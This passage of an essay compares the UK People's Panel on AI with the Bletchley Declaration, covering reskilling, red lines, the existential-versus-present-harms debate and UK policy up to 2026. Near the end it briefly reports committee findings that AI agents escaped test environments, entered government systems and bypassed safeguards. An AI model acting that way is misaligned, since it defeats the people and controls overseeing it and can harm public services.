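UK policy has moved closer to the panel's recommendations, though with more emphasis on using AI than on questioning it. In 2025 the government and a group of technology companies set a target of training 7.5 million workers in AI skills by 2030, which they later raised to 10 million. In November 2025 ministers announced that a revised curriculum for schools in England, due from 2028, would teach pupils to recognise misinformation, which is close to what the panel member asked for.

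### A safe transition at work

The fourth recommendation is for a safe transition, with training, into "a world of work alongside AI", with nobody left behind. The members suggested this could include an employer-funded tax pot for training and reskilling. They did not propose a rate or say whether all employers would pay, or only those that replace staff with AI. They also did not say whether self-employed people or those who had already lost their jobs could use the money.

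The UK already has something similar. Since 2017, employers with pay bills above £3 million have paid an apprenticeship levy of 0.5 per cent of their pay bill, less an allowance of £15,000. The government has begun widening the levy to cover shorter courses. But employers mostly spend the money on training their own staff, which does not help someone they have just made redundant.

A levy on pay also gives employers an incentive to replace staff with software. An employer with a pay bill of £10 million owes £35,000 a year. If it cuts that bill by a fifth by doing so, it owes £25,000, so its contribution falls just as its former staff need retraining. A levy on profits or redundancies might suit the panel's purpose better, although a levy on redundancies could make employers more reluctant to hire.

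Training also helps only if there is another job to train for. One member spoke of "moving the workforce into a different area", with equal opportunities to do so, but a 60-year-old whose occupation has disappeared may need an income more than a course. The panel's picture of 2028 includes "resilience" so that people who lose their jobs are not forgotten, and Davies's list of values includes protections for the right to work, but neither became a proposal on benefits or wages.

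The recommendation also accepts changes that some members had questioned earlier in the week. Davies reported that, after hearing about AI in the creative industries, panellists asked whether more efficient scriptwriting and film-making was worth it if it cost jobs or left less room for creativity. The civil society chapter addresses part of this concern by recommending that the government treat technology as a complement to human labour and consult on a bill covering AI at work, including commitments to consult the workers affected. This would give workers a say before they lose their jobs, whereas a training fund would help them only afterwards.

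### Starting from what is good for society

The sixth recommendation is the vaguest. It is for inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI is used "to enhance and balance human needs", but it doesn't specify those needs or how to balance them. It makes more sense alongside the panellist's question about starting from what is good for society, which led the break-out groups to ask where people want to live, whether they need schools, and how to deliver "health, happiness and choice".

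The panel's "postcard from the future" gives some answers. In its picture of 2028, published in Connected by Data's fourth bulletin, AI has brought:

- individualised learning, and education about AI that makes the future less frightening
- cheaper and more automated transport, with self-driving cars as an option
- cancer research, automated prescriptions and help for health staff with daily work
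- better crop rotation, which reduces global hunger
- affordable housing, through analysis of land use and better inheritance policies
- protection from harmful online content
- a better balance between work and life, less time at screens and more autonomy for people with limited mobility

Few of these depend on AI alone. Software can identify land for housing, but councils and ministers decide whether anyone builds on it, and inheritance policy is a political question. The list is still useful as a set of priorities. A government could check its AI spending against the list and ask, for example, how much goes towards helping disabled people.

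It is hard to judge whether an AI system "balances human needs". Jack Stilgoe, one of the panel's expert witnesses, has proposed asking who will benefit from a technology, who will lose out and whether it is reversible. A public body could answer those questions before buying a system, which would make the recommendation easier to apply.

### Which red lines could become rules

The panel's red lines are more specific than its vision, but some would be easier to turn into law than others. The clearest is that AI should not replace people in critical roles such as judges and jurors, or in court decisions. Parliament could reserve verdicts and sentencing for humans with a short clause, but it would still have to decide how much help a judge may take from AI, since summarising documents is very different from drafting a judgment. Davies included this red line in the sixth bulletin, but the panel's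 later chapter omits it.

The red lines against abusing personal data and against profiling that undermines equality are already largely law. UK data protection law restricts what organisations can do with personal data, and the Equality Act 2010 bans discrimination by employers and service providers whether or not they use AI. But breaches are often hard to prove. A rejected job applicant, for example, rarely sees how the software ranked anyone else. A record that investigators could open would also help here. The panel also objected to profiling that creates "an atmosphere of discrimination", but this would be harder to ban by law.

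The red line against increasing inequality or division in society is an aim that would be hard to enforce as a rule. Inequality depends on wages, taxes, housing and much else, so a court could not easily decide whether one AI system had raised it. A government could require developers or public bodies to assess the likely effects in advance, but an AI system that widened inequality could still pass the assessment.

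The ban on replacing human interaction where it is "the best option for society" is also only an aim until someone decides where that applies. Those decisions could lead to rules for particular services, such as a right to speak to a person about a benefits claim. There may be wide support for this, since the industry chapter also recommends that the government identify decisions that need human involvement and create a practical right to redress. The human rights committee's proposed consultation on banned uses would be an obvious place to list those decisions.

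Social media was the members' main example of AI already doing harm, through its effects on mental health and through misinformation. According to the panel's chapter, platforms' current uses of AI "frequently risk crossing these red lines". On the first day, members also discussed how companies should optimise social media algorithms and whether to change smart speakers' default recording settings. Rules on defaults are promising because regulators can check them easily and most people never change their default settings.

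The UK's Online Safety Act, which became law on 26 October 2023, the day after the panel's introductory call, covers part of this. It allows the regulator, Ofcom, to fine companies up to 10 per cent of their worldwide revenue, which matches the members' wish for serious consequences. But the Act deals mainly with illegal content and the protection of children, so it does not require the full disclosure of algorithms that one member asked for, and it gives adults little protection from feeds designed to keep them scrolling.

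## How the panel's priorities compare with the Bletchley Declaration

The countries at the summit agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the panel's second day in London, so the members could consider it when they wrote their recommendations two days later. The two texts have more in common than the campaigning around the summit suggested. They differ most on whether rules should be binding and on who gets a say.

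### The Declaration's argument

At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined them in October 2024. The countries say that AI already used in housing, employment, transport, education, health and justice brings both benefits and significant risks. They argue that frontier AI brings particular risks, because people may misuse it or it may act against its developers' intentions. They say these risks are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what the models can do, and that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic". Because many of the risks cross borders, they call on countries to deal with them together.

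Their agenda for frontier AI has two parts:

- identify the risks that worry all of them, and build a shared scientific understanding that keeps up with the technology
- develop policies in each country to match the risks, with more transparency from developers, better ways to test models and more expertise in government

The countries also promised to support an international research network and to meet again in 2024. They created no new law, regulator or penalty.

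The Declaration gives developers the main responsibility for testing frontier models. The next day, a smaller group agreed that governments should also have a role in testing new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China, Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had agreed to the Declaration but are not on this list, so the more practical agreement included fewer countries from the Global South.

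### Comparing the two texts

| | People's Panel | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Social media, job losses, inequality, abuse of personal data, AI as a possible weapon | Bias, privacy and other everyday risks; misuse and loss of control of frontier AI |
| Regulation | Binding law, global and national, with consequences for breaking it | "Pro-innovation and proportionate" rules that each country chooses, with shared principles and codes where appropriate |
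| Transparency | From all stakeholders, at all times | "Context-appropriate" openness about plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities |
| International cooperation | A global governing body that includes citizens | Existing international forums, a research network and more summits |
| Who takes part | Citizens, government, experts, civil society and industry | Governments, international bodies, companies, civil society and academia |

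The Bletchley Declaration's list of risks resembles the panel's but leaves out two of the panel's main worries. The Declaration notes that employers use AI but does not mention job losses. It warns of deceptive content but does not mention social media or its effects on mental health. It also treats climate only as an area where AI could help. The panel was less sure of this, and Davies quoted a member who doubted that people were using AI in the right ways to address climate change.

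The summit's discussions were closer to the panel's views on regulation than the Declaration was. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), several participants thought that companies' voluntary commitments would eventually need to be backed by law. Some suggested that governments might presume certain models dangerous until developers proved them safe. The participants left these ideas for later summits.

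The two approaches to transparency would complement each other. The Declaration encourages developers to disclose their plans for preventing harm, while the panel's flight recorder would provide evidence after a failure. Without the recorder, a company that had published an excellent safety plan could still reveal nothing about a failure.

The panel and the Declaration differ most on who takes part in decisions about AI. The Declaration never uses the word "citizen". It describes the public as people who should benefit from AI and have confidence in it, but gives them no role in decisions. Civil society organisations do have a role, but they choose their own causes, and the panel's chapter in *Perspectives from the AI Fringe 2023* argues that nothing can replace direct contact with people whose lives AI affects. Leaving citizens out is understandable, since governments as different as those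 of China, Saudi Arabia and the United States had to accept every line, and they were unlikely to agree on giving citizens a share of power.

However, some people at the summit did suggest involving the public. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired a roundtable on the risks of bringing frontier AI into society. Her summary, which the UK government published with the other chairs' conclusions in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), describes known frontier AI as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". It recommends that governments include a wide cross-section of citizens, for example on advisory boards. Connected by Data reported that Schaake also highlighted calls to choose some of these citizens at random, which the official summary doesn't mention. Scientists at another roundtable also wanted to hear from the public. The UK published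 the conclusions as the summit's chair and not as its own policy, so no government had to act on them.

The agreement between Schaake's roundtable and the panel is encouraging, but the two may not have reached their conclusions independently. The panel's members watched the summit's closing plenary and heard Schaake speak at the Fringe the day before they drafted their recommendations.

### The panel's review of the week

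Davies published the members' Friday review of the summit and the Fringe as two lists. The members were glad to hear:

- a focus on the creative industries, education, jobs and elections
- that the Declaration recognised the importance of AI safety, and comparisons with safety in nuclear power and aviation
- the need for regulation, and an emphasis on governance
- the politics of AI, and that not everyone thinks it is a good idea

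They wanted to hear more about:

- AI and climate
- the power that technologists hold, and who should have power
- the harm that AI already does, especially through social media
- practical safeguards in case someone uses AI as a weapon of mass destruction
- how to involve citizens, and democracy at all levels

The panel's request for safeguards against weapons of mass destruction suggests that ordinary people care about more than everyday harms. It goes a little further than the Declaration, in which the countries mostly promised to study such dangers and develop tests for them, though the members did not say what the safeguards would be. Their concern was reasonable, because the summit's roundtable on misuse had concluded that models like GPT-4 already made it slightly easier for unskilled attackers to design biological or chemical weapons.

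The Bletchley Declaration calls everyday issues such as fairness, privacy and bias "critically important" and affirms the urgency of addressing them. But its two-part agenda covers only frontier AI. For everyday risks, it mainly welcomes work being done elsewhere. The panel's complaint therefore applies more to the follow-up than to the declaration's wording.

The panel's chapter, which Connected by Data edited, draws the contrast more sharply than the members' own lists do. It argues that government policy should be judged by whether AI delivers public good against clear public priorities, rather than by the question "Did we prevent the worst harms?" People who ask for protection against weapons of mass destruction presumably want the worst harms prevented too. Davies came closer to their view at the end of the bulletin, asking whether the public could help set the agenda for future summits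 so that those summits took safety seriously both now and in the long term.

### The dispute over emphasis

The main public criticism came two days before the summit, in the open letter that Connected by Data had helped to coordinate. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes the letter's complaint that the summit was "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier AI, meaning threats to humanity's survival. The signatories wanted attention for people who had been sacked by an algorithm or whose postcode had counted against them in a loan application. They argued that dealing with these problems would provide a basis for managing future ones. They were criticising the summit's agenda and guest list, since the Declaration had not yet been published.

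The complaint about the guest list is the easier one to support. About 150 people attended the summit. On its first day, some of the civil society participants issued a statement, which the Center for Democracy & Technology published as *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). They wrote that only a small subset of the groups working on AI had been invited, and that their own views could not substitute for those of the communities affected. They also called for real enforcement of existing laws and for testing independent of industry. The 12 signatories included the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works on extreme risks, so the criticism came partly from people who take frontier risks seriously.

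The official consultation beforehand did little to involve the public. City AM's *Why the next part of the Government's AI safety plan* supports Davies's complaint about the lack of direct discussion, reporting that the consultation's only open elements were question-and-answer sessions on X and LinkedIn. According to the UK Government's summary, some of the people consulted suggested that engaging citizens was central to finding out how AI interacts with society.

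Tennison and Davies go further, arguing that describing AI as new and complex lets its creators set the terms, because everyone else seems too ignorant to object. They say such narratives do this "intentionally", but give no evidence for that. The effect also has limits, since members of their own panel followed a debate about frontier AI and formed opinions on it.

The Chair's Summary records summit participants' view that addressing frontier risks is "not mutually exclusive" with addressing existing harms, and that current harms need the same energy and urgency. Four national academies, in the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, also called for systems to deal with both. Academics writing in The Conversation had worried that the theme of "safety" would be too narrow, but afterwards called their worries "somewhat misplaced" because the Declaration covered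 so much. They were less impressed by its "highly unstructured" list of values, and thought turning the list into regulation would need wide democratic participation.

Governments can work on both kinds of risk, but they have limited money, staff and time. The summit's most concrete results were the testing plan, a scientific report on frontier AI and the UK's new AI Safety Institute. The institute's remit included bias and misinformation, but most of the summit's new effort went to frontier AI.

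It is harder to establish whether talk of catastrophe causes neglect of present harms. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, reviewed 167 papers and sorted the risks and harms in them into 14 categories. They argue that the summit contributed to a "visibility gap" between speculative risks and real consequences. Their review is good evidence that researchers had already documented many harms, but it did not test whether officials would have done more about them if they had worried less about catastrophe.

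*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) examines the causal claims one at a time. Critics say, for example, that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, and that this distracts from AI's harms. Swoboda and colleagues reply that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that more investment could also pay for work on current problems. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, but the argument is sound, though limited.

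The best direct evidence is about the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the UK. Each participant read five news items about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or read nothing. Reading about catastrophic risks raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely throughout. In the second experiment, participants who read about catastrophic risks rated immediate harms as less serious by 0.42 points out of ten, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction, but the third and largest experiment did not reproduce this.

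These results fit the panel well, since its members worried about social media and weapons of mass destruction in the same week. A voter can worry about both, but a government department has to divide a limited budget between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes this distinction and concludes that the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention is still an open question.

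### Whether the division still holds in 2026

In 2023, the summit's roundtable on loss of control concluded that existing systems were relatively easy to control. They needed a human to prompt them, generally failed at planning over time and could do little in the real world. By November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had reported that AI agents had broken out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. The Medicare breach in Australia is one example, and *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) mentions others involving government bodies in the United States and Canada.

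Misuse has also reached public services. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the Prime Minister saying there was evidence that AI assisted a cyberattack on the UK's work and pensions ministry in late November. Cybersecurity was one of the two areas of frontier risk that most concerned the countries at Bletchley. The ministry pays people's benefits, so an attack on it is hard to see as remote or purely technical.

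So the open letter's word "remote" no longer fits, at least for smaller losses of control. None of these incidents came close to threatening humanity's survival, and a loss of control on that scale is still a forecast. The AI Security Institute (formerly the Safety Institute) wrote to Burnham that companies are using AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. In the passage Burnham read to MPs, published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the institute said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go.

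Later evidence has supported the letter's other claim, that AI was already harming people. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights described sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause. It found that existing law was patchy and that no single body coordinated the regulation of AI. Most of these harms do not require a frontier model, so better control of the most advanced systems would not prevent them.

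The UK has no dedicated law for frontier AI safety. Its expert institute for frontier AI has no power to compel companies, and everyday harms are left to a patchwork of older laws and regulators. General reluctance to regulate explains this at least as well as distraction by frontier risk, which should by now have produced strong law on frontier AI and little on other harms.

The government still seems unsure where to start. Breese describes legislators as caught between preventing future catastrophe and addressing present harm. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said there was no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could outmanoeuvre human control, partly on the grounds that copyright law makes it illegal to train such a model in Britain. A lawyer told Breese that this was an overstatement,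 since a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks being sued, which is different from a ban. The first gap on the business committee's list is that the UK has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. Without that definition, ministers have no agreed way to decide what to regulate first.

In practice, the government may put security first. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed adding a clause to its cyber security bill giving it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems. This would help with misuse and loss of control but do little for a worker whom software had wrongly flagged for discipline.

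Campaigners have been quicker to combine the two sets of concerns. In March 2026 a US coalition of conservatives, progressives, trade unions and faith groups published 34 principles on AI, described in AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). They include keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power and holding companies accountable. The panel had asked for much the same mixture. According to Davies, the members' discussion of smart speakers and social media on the first day suggested that rules for familiar technology could guide the regulation of frontier AI. This connection is sensible because both kinds of technology raise questions such as who can inspect a system and who answers for its mistakes.
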